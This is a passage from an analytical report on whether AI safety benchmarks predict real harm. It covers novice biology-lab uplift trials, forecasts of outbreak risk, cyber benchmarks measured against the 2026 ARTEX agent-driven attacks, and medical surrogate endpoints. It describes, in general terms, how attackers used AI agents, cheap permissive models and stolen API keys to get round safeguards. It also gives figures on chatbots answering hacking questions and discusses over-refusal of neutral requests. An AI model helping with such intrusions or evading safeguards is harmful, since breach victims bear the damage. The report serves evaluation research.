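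Cell culture is the most informative core task because more than half of the participants succeeded at it. The difference between the groups' success rates, 69% against 55%, fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80% against 63%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers compared the groups on several tasks, so one such result could be due to chance, but it is consistent with the pooled estimate.

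### Unskilled hands or bad advice

A common explanation for the gap between test scores and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and can't easily write down. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most relevant techniques have been public for decades and that the hard part is carrying them out. Even moving liquid with a pipette can take students more than 50 attempts to learn. If lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, a model that writes better instructions won't help novices much.

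Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little security. The trial supports both sides to some extent. About four fifths of the novices passed the pipetting test, and 55% of those without AI or a teacher learned to culture cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from text.

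Later evidence points to a different problem, that the models were often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports on a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, which checked participants' conversations with the models against their laboratory notebooks for the molecular cloning task. Participants do part of that task on a computer, choosing materials and a method before doing anything by hand, and a model that outscores virologists should be good at that part.

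Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 of the 77 people in the model group as starting their last attempt with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, or 41%. The original analysis had instead counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which put the success rate at 21% and made it look as though the rest had failed at the hands-on work. Many of them had requested several things at once and then used the wrong ones.

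This means poor planning stopped more people than the original figures suggest, and poor bench technique stopped fewer. The 41% may be too high for everyone else, though, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Bad advice explains the lack of a difference between the groups only if people without models made fewer such mistakes or had other advantages. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Novices have little to check such answers against, so they may miss errors that an expert might notice.

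Some participants may have used the models badly. Two fifths of the group never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have commented on a picture of their cells. However, neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded pictures predicted success at cell culture. Heavier use may still have helped, because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help, and this could have hidden any benefit.

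*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports similar trouble in a smaller trial. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told participants to press a red button on machines that had none. The researchers then switched to OpenAI's o1, which participants used through text. Three of the five people with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

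If o1 made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about 26% of the time. The second attempts add little evidence, because the published total for the internet group (three of five) doesn't match the individual results, which add up to two. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like this will rarely be large enough for significance tests, so they should concentrate on how AI helps or misleads people. The red buttons are a good example of what such observation can find. But a developer deciding on safeguards also needs to know how large the effect is, which it can't learn from watching ten people.

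### From laboratory skill to outbreaks

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these median predictions:

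| Forecasters | Success with internet only | Success with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Everyone | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what novices could do without AI. There were only 17 virologists, so their ranking below the other groups is tentative. This is a rare case in which someone checked expert estimates of uplift against a measurement, and most were too high. SaferAI's cyber estimates depend on similar judgements, although they may not have the same error.

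The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, now knowing the trial's results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Most of the 65 had overestimated how much AI would help novices, but only 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak's probability, while 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

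Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial with newer models. If 5% of novices with models completed the core tasks, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%. If 25% did, against 5% without models, it was 0.7%, and if half did, it was 1.3%. A fivefold increase in the success rate therefore only about doubled the estimated risk, and a tenfold increase a little more than quadrupled it.

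These medians lie close to a straight line, with a risk of 0.2% regardless of how novices perform, plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of novice success. At 5% success, about a third of the risk would then depend on novices' skill. That seems reasonable, because the question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by trained people. Even a skilled novice would need a motive, the materials and a way to spread the disease. In terms of the cyberattack formula, the trial helps estimate the probability that one kind of attacker succeeds at part of one kind of attempt, but provides almost no information about how many people would try.

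The survey records opinions about the link between skill and outbreaks, and such outbreaks are too rare for anyone to check those opinions against a count. In the first round, the middle half of the forecasters ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The range narrowed sharply in the second round, which Parry and colleagues attribute partly to the trial's results. But the forecasters had also seen one another's answers by then, and people can converge without becoming more accurate. Forecasters who knew more about the laboratory didn't see the risk very differently either. The 15 who had predicted the trial best started with a median of 0.18%.

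### Whether novices are the people to test

Much of the argument about these trials is about who should take part. The case for studying novices is that they far outnumber trained biologists. In a country of 100 million people, 100,000 of them trained biologists, if one person in a million in either group tried to cause an epidemic, there would be about 100 untrained attackers and 0.1 trained ones. A trained attacker would have to be about a thousand times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same risk.

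That ratio is plausible, since making a dangerous virus from scratch may be almost impossible for most people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had trained scientists among its members. Trained people can also ask a model better questions and notice its wrong answers, so they will probably benefit from it before novices do. If developers wait for a novice trial to show a large effect, they may learn about the danger late.

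Some evidence suggests that models are more useful to people with training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes junior researchers who carried out successful gene-editing experiments with help from the AI system CRISPR-GPT. They had some training and the system was built for that work, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of Active Site's novices. The review also finds that the effect of AI may depend on the user's expertise and seems larger for digital than for physical work.

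In the METR essay, Righetti calls for trials with experts too, but expects them to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and there is no agreed measure of success for research that nobody has done before. Experts also differ from one another far more than novices do. One way to handle these differences would be to have each expert do two comparable tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that expert's two results.

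Even for novices, the trial may understate what a determined person could achieve. Participants couldn't email anyone, post questions on forums or study at home, and they had to stop after eight weeks. A real attacker could take a year and learn to use the models properly. Other parts of the design made the tasks easier than they would be for an attacker. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, switched off the models' safety classifiers and let participants attempt the tasks separately rather than as one project. These differences affect how often people succeed, but it's hard to say whether they make AI's contribution look larger or smaller, and Righetti leaves that question open.

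### Newer models and regular trials

All of these participants used models from 2025 or earlier, and no published trial seems to have put novices in a laboratory with a 2026 model. The closest study, by Rodriguez and colleagues, found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. This removes some known causes of failure, so a repeat would probably find more uplift. It is unclear how much more, because participants who got past the planning stage would still have to do the work by hand. Before this reanalysis, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. Those figures may be too low, because many of the 2025 failures began with a bad plan.

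The newer human trials that companies report involve planning on paper. Anthropic ran one in virology with Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, participants' protocols contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Mythos Preview also scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, 57.4% against 48.3%, so people using the higher-scoring model wrote better plans in this case. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and people using the still older Opus 4.5 had fewer critical failures (5.6) than those using Opus 4.6.

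Other evidence suggests that 2026 models still have more knowledge than they can apply. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five models the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't used it. However, the criteria reflect what each laboratory decided, so a model could lose marks for a different choice that was just as good.

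MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known biological or chemical weapons. The company did not wait for a laboratory trial to show a large effect, and its assessments now focus on whether models can replace or speed up experts. MCNAIR wants Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants.

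Such evaluations have been rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) found that only one of seven leading AI companies, Anthropic, had reported a human trial for biological risks. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan.

Righetti's METR essay proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with benchmarks covering the models released in between. Testing every release in a trial would be impractical, because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Staffing is a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology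 benchmark (unrelated to LabBench).

The Active Site trial can't do the check that Righetti has in mind, because participants could switch freely among models and the trial gives only one overall result for mid-2025 AI. It shows that beating virologists on a test doesn't guarantee a large benefit to novices, but it can't show whether a model that scores 60% helps more than one that scores 40%. Testing that would take several trials, or one trial with a separate group for each model.

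The trials would also need about 320 participants per group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, which Righetti gives as an example of a result that would matter for policy, with the same chance requires only about 80 per group, roughly what Active Site had. Regular trials of the present size could therefore catch a sudden jump but would often miss gradual improvement. Easier tasks or more time would help, because more people would finish.

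Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which excludes models published for anyone to download. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can still tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a large effect a few months after release.

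## Do cyber benchmarks predict real attacks?

Cyberattacks are the easiest kind of misuse to compare with a safety metric, because they happen every day and some countries require companies to report the resulting data breaches. Human-caused epidemics are too rare for such a comparison. AI-assisted cyberattacks rose sharply in several countries in the autumn of 2026, so there was much more to compare from then on.

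### What capability tests leave out

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that tests of hacking ability reveal little about risk on their own, because they don't show whether attackers will adopt a tool or how much they would gain from it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example was phishing. Studies had shown that language models write effective phishing emails, and ChatGPT made that ability widely available in November 2022. But the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free domain names. Cheap domain names may therefore have mattered more to phishers than good prose. Some scammers may even write implausible emails on purpose, so that only the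 most gullible people reply. In that case, testing how convincing a model's emails are would not show how useful they are to those scammers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

They propose judging adoption by whether a tool cuts costs, lets attackers hit many targets at once, requires little skill, and gets past defences at least as well as existing methods. To judge impact, they ask who would use the tool, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and whether it brings in new attackers.

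The researchers tried this on chatbots used as hacking assistants. They wrote 100 technical questions an attacker might ask, such as how to search part of a Linux system for passwords. Each question had a neutral version and a version that revealed the malicious purpose. They graded answers to the neutral versions by looking for expected strings or running the model's code in a simulation. For comparison, they gave the models 40 openly malicious requests from HarmBench.

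| Model | Answered HarmBench requests | Answered when purpose was clear | Answered neutral version | Answered neutral version correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have scored 92% on a refusal benchmark made of those HarmBench requests, although it answered 93% of the neutral questions. Refusing the neutral questions would often be wrong, since system administrators ask them too.

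Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate, even though the chatbots complied with over 90% of requests and answered correctly about half the time. The chatbots helped attackers work and learn somewhat faster, but didn't make attacks much cheaper or let attackers hit many more targets. Users still needed enough knowledge to ask the right questions and use the answers, and the attacks were of familiar kinds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged these factors without putting numbers on them, so another analyst could reasonably disagree. They named developments that would change their rating, including a more accurate open model without safety training and a freely available tool that automated the work after a break-in.

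### Testing the costly steps

If attackers' adoption of AI depends on what it saves them, a benchmark should test the steps of an attack that take the most time, money or skill. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to identify these bottlenecks. They analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and chose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and flooding a service with traffic. They then looked for bottlenecks in these, using records of past breaches and experts' estimates of what each step had required.

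Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker spends 100 hours on an attack: 70 finding a way in, 20 writing malware and 10 writing emails. A model that writes perfect emails instantly saves 10 hours, so the attacker can carry out 11% more attacks in the same time. A mediocre model that halves the time spent finding a way in saves 35 hours, which allows 54% more attacks. The first model would score higher on a benchmark that tested emails, and would score well on one that gave each step equal weight.

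Rodriguez and colleagues therefore want evaluations to measure how long a step takes with and without AI, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill it still requires, and whether the attacker can repeat it against many targets. They compare this to measuring inflation, where economists track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Evaluators could similarly track how hard a fixed set of attacks is to carry out as new models appear.

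The researchers then gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers concluded that AI mostly made attackers faster and let them do more, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also concluded that existing tests focused too much on exploiting vulnerabilities.

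These results don't yet measure how much time AI saves attackers. A model that succeeds at 40% of evasion tasks might save an attacker weeks or almost nothing, depending on how long the tasks would otherwise take. The success rates are also imprecise because the samples are small, with a rate of 6% reflecting one success in 16. Much of the evidence on how attackers use AI came from known state-linked groups using Gemini, so amateurs and users of other models may have different bottlenecks.

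*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later study from Anthropic, covers a broader mix of attackers. It classifies what 832 banned accounts used Claude for between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these accounts, 84% used it partly to evade defences, which supports the call for more evasion tests. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, or going from one compromised machine to others, but those accounts had some of the highest risk scores. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions didn't cover lateral movement. The question-and-answer use in their case study was also no longer typical, at least among these accounts, since 80% had used Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself.

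The dataset also suggests that testing each step separately isn't enough. The highest-scoring attacker, a group behind an espionage campaign, used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built software around the model that let the model carry out most of the campaign with little human involvement. A benchmark of separate steps could miss this, so testers also need to run whole attacks with the kinds of software that attackers use.

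Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The rise looks like a warning of what came later, though better detection may explain part of it. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and their score measures how concerning an account's activity is, not whether an attack succeeded.

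### The attacks of autumn 2026

In July 2026 a developer released ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI agents to break into computer systems. The developer intended it for penetration testing, in which organisations pay someone to look for weaknesses in their defences. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that attackers had been using it since at least August (*FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Some gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target. ARTEX has no model of its own, and attackers most often connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and do little to block requests described as penetration testing.

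Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a noticeable rise in attacks with such tools since September, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. Some led to intrusions or disrupted services. In advice of 24 November, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting default or leaked passwords, badly configured systems and weaknesses in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, rather than new or even known software vulnerabilities.

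Japan has the clearest numbers. According to Jiji Press' *Information on 260 M. People in Japan Compromised since April*, the country's privacy regulator received fewer than 200 breach reports a month until June, then 212 in July, 235 in August, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. *Double Trouble* puts the total since April at 2,094, which leaves 514 for April to June, or about 171 a month. Reports therefore rose about ninefold, from fewer than six a day in spring to 52 a day in October.

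On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been using AI since at least October to automate several stages of intrusions into critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that officials increasingly suspected hackers affiliated with China of several recent intrusions into government systems. China denies this, and the full extent of the intrusions is unclear.

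### Whether the scores gave warning

The benchmarks did give some warning. Between October 2025 and early 2026, the best models went from solving about half of Cybench to nearly all of it, and attacks rose roughly half a year later. This fits an objection discussed by Lukošiūtė and Swanda, that testing many capabilities is a worthwhile early warning because nobody can predict which ones attackers will adopt. But nobody could have told from the scores how long the delay would be. Cheap models may have needed those months to become good enough, or they may already have been good enough while attackers lacked a convenient tool. The rise began within about two months of ARTEX's release, so the tool is a likely trigger, but one wave of attacks isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

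The scores were less useful for predicting how the attacks would work. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest test was a simulated company network called Zero Energy, where the testers had not planted a way in. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This is a large improvement, though the NCSC cautions that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The autumn attackers mostly didn't need that ability because they were looking for badly defended organisations.

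Cost can matter more than skill in determining whether an attack happens. Suppose 2% of exposed systems have a weakness that any competent hacker could find, and checking each system takes two hours of work at $50 an hour. Each successful break-in then costs $5,000, so the attack loses money if the stolen data sells for $500. An AI agent that checks a system for $1 lowers the cost per success to $50 and makes the attack profitable, even though it can do nothing the hacker couldn't. A benchmark made of such easy tasks would miss this change because AI systems would have reached top scores on it long before. Measuring the cost per successful break-in would reveal it.

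This is close to the measure that Rodriguez and colleagues proposed. Their expectation that AI would mainly increase speed and scale held up well, but their breakdown by skill doesn't match ARTEX as closely. Gemini 2.0 Flash had done best at avoiding detection and poorly at gathering information, whereas ARTEX is particularly good at finding overlooked systems and generates so much traffic that it may set off alarms. This suggests that a profile of AI's strengths can go out of date within 18 months. It doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong, because the models and software were different.

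Expert forecasts were only partly right too. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks that exploit known vulnerabilities in systems without the latest security updates. Attacks did increase, but in the autumn wave the attackers mostly got in by other routes. The forecast may still be right about attacks in general. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, cites Verizon data in which the share of breaches that began with an exploited vulnerability rose from 20% to 31%.

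The scores also couldn't be used to predict who would attack. ARTEX's users included a seven-person gang in South Korea and an espionage group. In October, a Japanese academic said in The Straits Times article *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* that there was no evidence of direct state involvement in the attacks there. Two months later, American officials suspected that their own systems had been attacked by Chinese hackers. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework was more useful because it treated a free, easy-to-use tool as a reason to expect more attackers, though it didn't predict when such a tool would appear.

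No benchmark score gave an expected number of attacks, either. The nine attack models by Murray and colleagues imply that an AI model that saturates the benchmarks would cause more harm, but they estimate losses in dollars, not the number of breach reports. The scale of the ARTEX attacks is still hard to establish. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports that the espionage group Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that the group breached about 140 targets in 11 days. Both cite the security company CrowdStrike.

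### Obstacles to a clean test

Breach reports are an imperfect measure of attacks. Japan's figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies, and they date break-ins by when a company discovers and reports them, which may be long after they happened. One attack can also produce many reports. ASCII's *今年は情報流出が多すぎた！ あなたが選ぶ2026年の重大サイバー事件トップ5は？* (2026) counts 85 disclosures by publicly traded Japanese companies and their subsidiaries in one week of November. Of these, 67 stemmed from attacks on shared suppliers, including 56 from a single email service. By contrast, 36% of the incidents that the research firm MM Research counted from January to September involved an outside party, according to *サイバー攻撃による情報漏えい急増* (2026).

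If those shares applied to the regulator's reports for October and spring, the number of breaches not involving a supplier would have roughly tripled instead of rising ninefold. This correction is rough because the three counts cover different companies, but it still leaves a large increase. MM Research's count rose by 138% between September and October, according to TRT Haber's *Financial Times*.

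British incident totals may also not be comparable from year to year. Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* reports that the NCSC handled 204 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2025, and ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports 80 in the following year. But partway through that second year, the agency's head said it was still handling four a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026), and at that rate it would have reached 80 in 20 weeks. A change in how the agency counts seems more likely than a steep fall in attacks, so a correlation between these totals and benchmark scores would probably reflect the change in counting.

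It is often unclear whether an attacker used AI. *Double Trouble* describes AI as the suspected cause of many Japanese breaches, but its figures don't separate those cases from the rest. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, and that the FBI says the true numbers may be higher. Victims may see only a stolen password or a burst of traffic. Developers can sometimes see more, but not when attackers run open models on their own computers. Stolen access keys also make it harder to tell who is using a model. Amazon found one ARTEX campaign that stole keys to AI services and used them to pay for the search for more keys.

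Defences and safeguards change in response to the capabilities that the benchmarks measure. If companies replace default passwords after a warning, attacks may fall while scores keep rising. Developers also restrict the models that score highest. Anthropic, for example, withheld its most capable model from the wider public while it studied the model's hacking abilities, and added systems that block prohibited requests as they come in.

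These restrictions can hide a real connection between scores and harm. If one model solves every hacking test but its developer allows only vetted users, while another solves 60% and anyone can download it, attackers will use the second. The lower-scoring model will then appear in more attacks, even if attackers would have done far more damage with the first had it been unrestricted. The prevalence of DeepSeek's cheap models in ARTEX attacks therefore doesn't show that capability is irrelevant.

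Researchers also lack a comparison group, because a new model or a free tool usually becomes available almost everywhere at once. Comparing countries doesn't solve this. From January to September, Japan had about half as many reported cyberattacks per person as the United States, but in October it had 43% more, according to an analyst cited by TRT Haber. Attackers in either country could use ARTEX and the same models, so a benchmark score can't explain why Japan's position changed so quickly, though differences in defences, reporting rules or attackers' choice of targets could.

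### Records that would allow one

More breach totals wouldn't overcome these obstacles. Chance alone would rarely move a monthly count of 171 by more than about 26 in either direction, if the reports were independent, so the Japanese increase is already far too large to be a fluke. What is missing is a description of each attack, and an incident report could include the following:

| What to record | What it would help determine |
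|---|---|
| Model, version and surrounding software | Whether higher-scoring models do more damage when attackers can use them |
| How the attacker got access to the model | Whether attackers avoided safeguards by using stolen keys or open models |
| Steps done by AI and by people, with times | Whether AI speeds up the steps that the benchmark predicts |
| Weakness used and defences in place | Whether attackers became more capable or targets became easier |
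| Failed attempts | How often attacks succeed |
| Link to an attack on a shared supplier | How many separate attacks occurred |

Investigators would need to fill in the same form for attacks without AI, to provide a baseline.

The times for each step could partly make up for the lack of a comparison group. Suppose a new model does much better on tests of finding exposed systems but no better on lateral movement. If the benchmark is valid, the time attackers spend finding systems should fall more than the time they spend on lateral movement. A general change, such as more attackers or stricter reporting rules, would be less likely to produce that pattern. Evaluators would have to publish the prediction before looking at the incidents, because with 14 categories of tactics they could easily find a match afterwards.

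Some of these records already exist. Anthropic's dataset links accounts to particular techniques, though only for Claude and only where the company noticed the misuse. The FBI identified the models in use by examining ARTEX installations that attackers controlled, and researchers had found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026). Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents for about a month. Decoys are especially useful because they also capture attempts that would have failed against a real target, and victims seldom notice or report failed attempts.

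Researchers could also study the delay between scores and attacks without waiting for another wave of attacks, because copies of ARTEX still circulate and anyone who saved older open models can still use them. Running ARTEX with models from successive months against the same isolated test network would show when cheap models became good enough for these attacks. If they were good enough by late 2025, the delay was probably due to the lack of a tool. If they became good enough only in the summer of 2026, the scores of cheap open models would have been a better warning than those of the leading models.

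## How have other fields tied a metric to harm?

Medical researchers, unlike people studying cyberattacks, can randomly give a treatment to some patients and then compare the number of deaths in each group. But this can take years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of survival or illness. This measurement, called a surrogate endpoint, is a proxy like a refusal score, and medical researchers have good evidence about how such proxies fail.

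### Substitute outcomes in medicine

After a heart attack, people with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly than people without them. In the 1980s, doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, and then randomly assigned the patients for whom it did to take the drug or a placebo. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate measure, suppression of irregular beats, before the main part of the trial began.

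After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking flecainide or encainide (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%), according to NEJM Journal Watch. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for most of the difference (43 against 16). Milder problems such as fainting were about equally common in both groups, so monitoring them wouldn't have revealed the danger.

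The correlation between irregular beats and death was real. What doctors needed to know was whether changing the beats with these drugs would change the number of deaths. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition for this in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). If $S$ is the surrogate measured after treatment and $Z$ is the treatment a patient received, then

$$P(\text{death}\mid S,Z)=P(\text{death}\mid S)$$

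The Prentice criteria require that, once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict their chance of dying. Encyclopedia of Cancer's *Prentice Criteria* explains that this requires treatment to affect the outcome through a single pathway, which runs through the surrogate.

In an invented example, 10% of patients with irregular heartbeats die, compared with 5% of patients without them. The irregular beats stop in 80% of patients on a drug and 20% of patients on a placebo. If the drug has no other effect, 6% of the drug group die, compared with 9% of the placebo group. Now suppose the drug also damages the heart in another way that adds six percentage points to each patient's risk of death. The drug group's death rate is then 12%, even though the drug suppresses irregular beats just as well. Comparing only patients whose irregular beats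 stopped would reveal the harm, because 11% of them die on the drug and 5% on the placebo. But that comparison requires counting deaths, which using irregular beats as a surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

A paper by Berger, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, shows that even when a surrogate meets the condition, a treatment can affect the surrogate without affecting the outcome. For example, if very high and very low blood pressure are equally deadly, a drug that moves patients from one to the other changes their blood pressure a great deal but doesn't reduce deaths.

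For a safety metric, the "treatment" is whatever a developer does to raise the score, such as training a model on prompts that resemble a public test. If models trained this way do more harm in use than other models with the same refusal score, the score fails Prentice's condition.

### How US drug regulators grade a surrogate

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts surrogates into three grades in its *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*. Researchers are still evaluating a "candidate" surrogate. A "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale, from biology or from patterns of disease, but too little clinical data behind it. A "validated" one also has strong clinical evidence that an effect on the surrogate predicts a specific benefit. Blood pressure is validated for predicting strokes because many trials, using a range of drugs, found that lowering it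 prevented strokes. Trials of a single drug couldn't have shown whether the benefit came from lower pressure or from something else the drug did.

A validated surrogate endpoint can support ordinary approval of a drug, while one that is only reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit can support accelerated approval for a serious disease. After accelerated approval, the manufacturer has to run a trial to confirm the benefit, and many manufacturers were slow to do this. Congress has since let the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval, as FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) notes.

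The record of accelerated approval is mixed. In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way between 2012 and 2020. They estimated that about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, got early access to these drugs. About 80% of them took a drug for a use that the FDA later fully approved, but only 45% took one for a use shown to extend life. Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68% of the years of life gained.

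Full approval is therefore weaker confirmation of clinical benefit than it sounds. One reason, according to Naci and colleagues, is that the confirming trial relied on a surrogate again for more than half of accelerated approvals. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) reported a similar gap for 46 cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017. The FDA converted 63% to regular approval, while 43% had demonstrated a clinical benefit.

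Patients want benefits other than longer survival. In *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, 34 of 102 confirming trials found a survival benefit, and 14 of the 35 that reported on quality of life found an improvement. Someone with no other treatment might reasonably accept an unproven drug. An industry-backed research group quoted in Newsmax's *Report Calls for More Scrutiny in FDA Drug Approvals* (2026) says the system is largely working as intended. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, whose report prompted that reply, wants the FDA to choose surrogates more carefully and score the quality of each trial's evidence, so that it can spot trials likely to fail or run late.

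The FDA can reject a drug despite good results on a surrogate measure, such as slower cancer progression. In November 2026 it rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug that cut the risk of the disease worsening or the patient dying by 48%. According to IBTimes UK's *FDA Rejects Promising Lung Cancer Drug Despite 48% Reduction in Risk* (2026), patients typically went 6.8 months before their cancer progressed, compared with 4.4 months on chemotherapy alone, but the trial found no statistically significant gain in survival. BioSpace's *Ivonescimab’s changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design* reports that the FDA was also concerned about side effects and about where the evidence came from, since 93% of the events behind the main result occurred in China. Regulators were asking whether a result from one population would apply to another, which few users of AI benchmarks check.

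A drug has the same composition in the trial and in the pharmacy, and the FDA approves it for a stated disease. General-purpose AI models have neither a stable design nor a defined use. Developers replace them within months, so a three-year confirming study would describe a product few people still used.

For everyday failures, though, AI developers have an advantage over drug companies, because they can observe millions of conversations within days and randomly assign users to different versions of a model. A developer could train several versions to reach the same refusal score by different methods, then compare how often they fail in real use. That would almost directly test Prentice's condition, though not for catastrophes.

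### One failure in a billion hours

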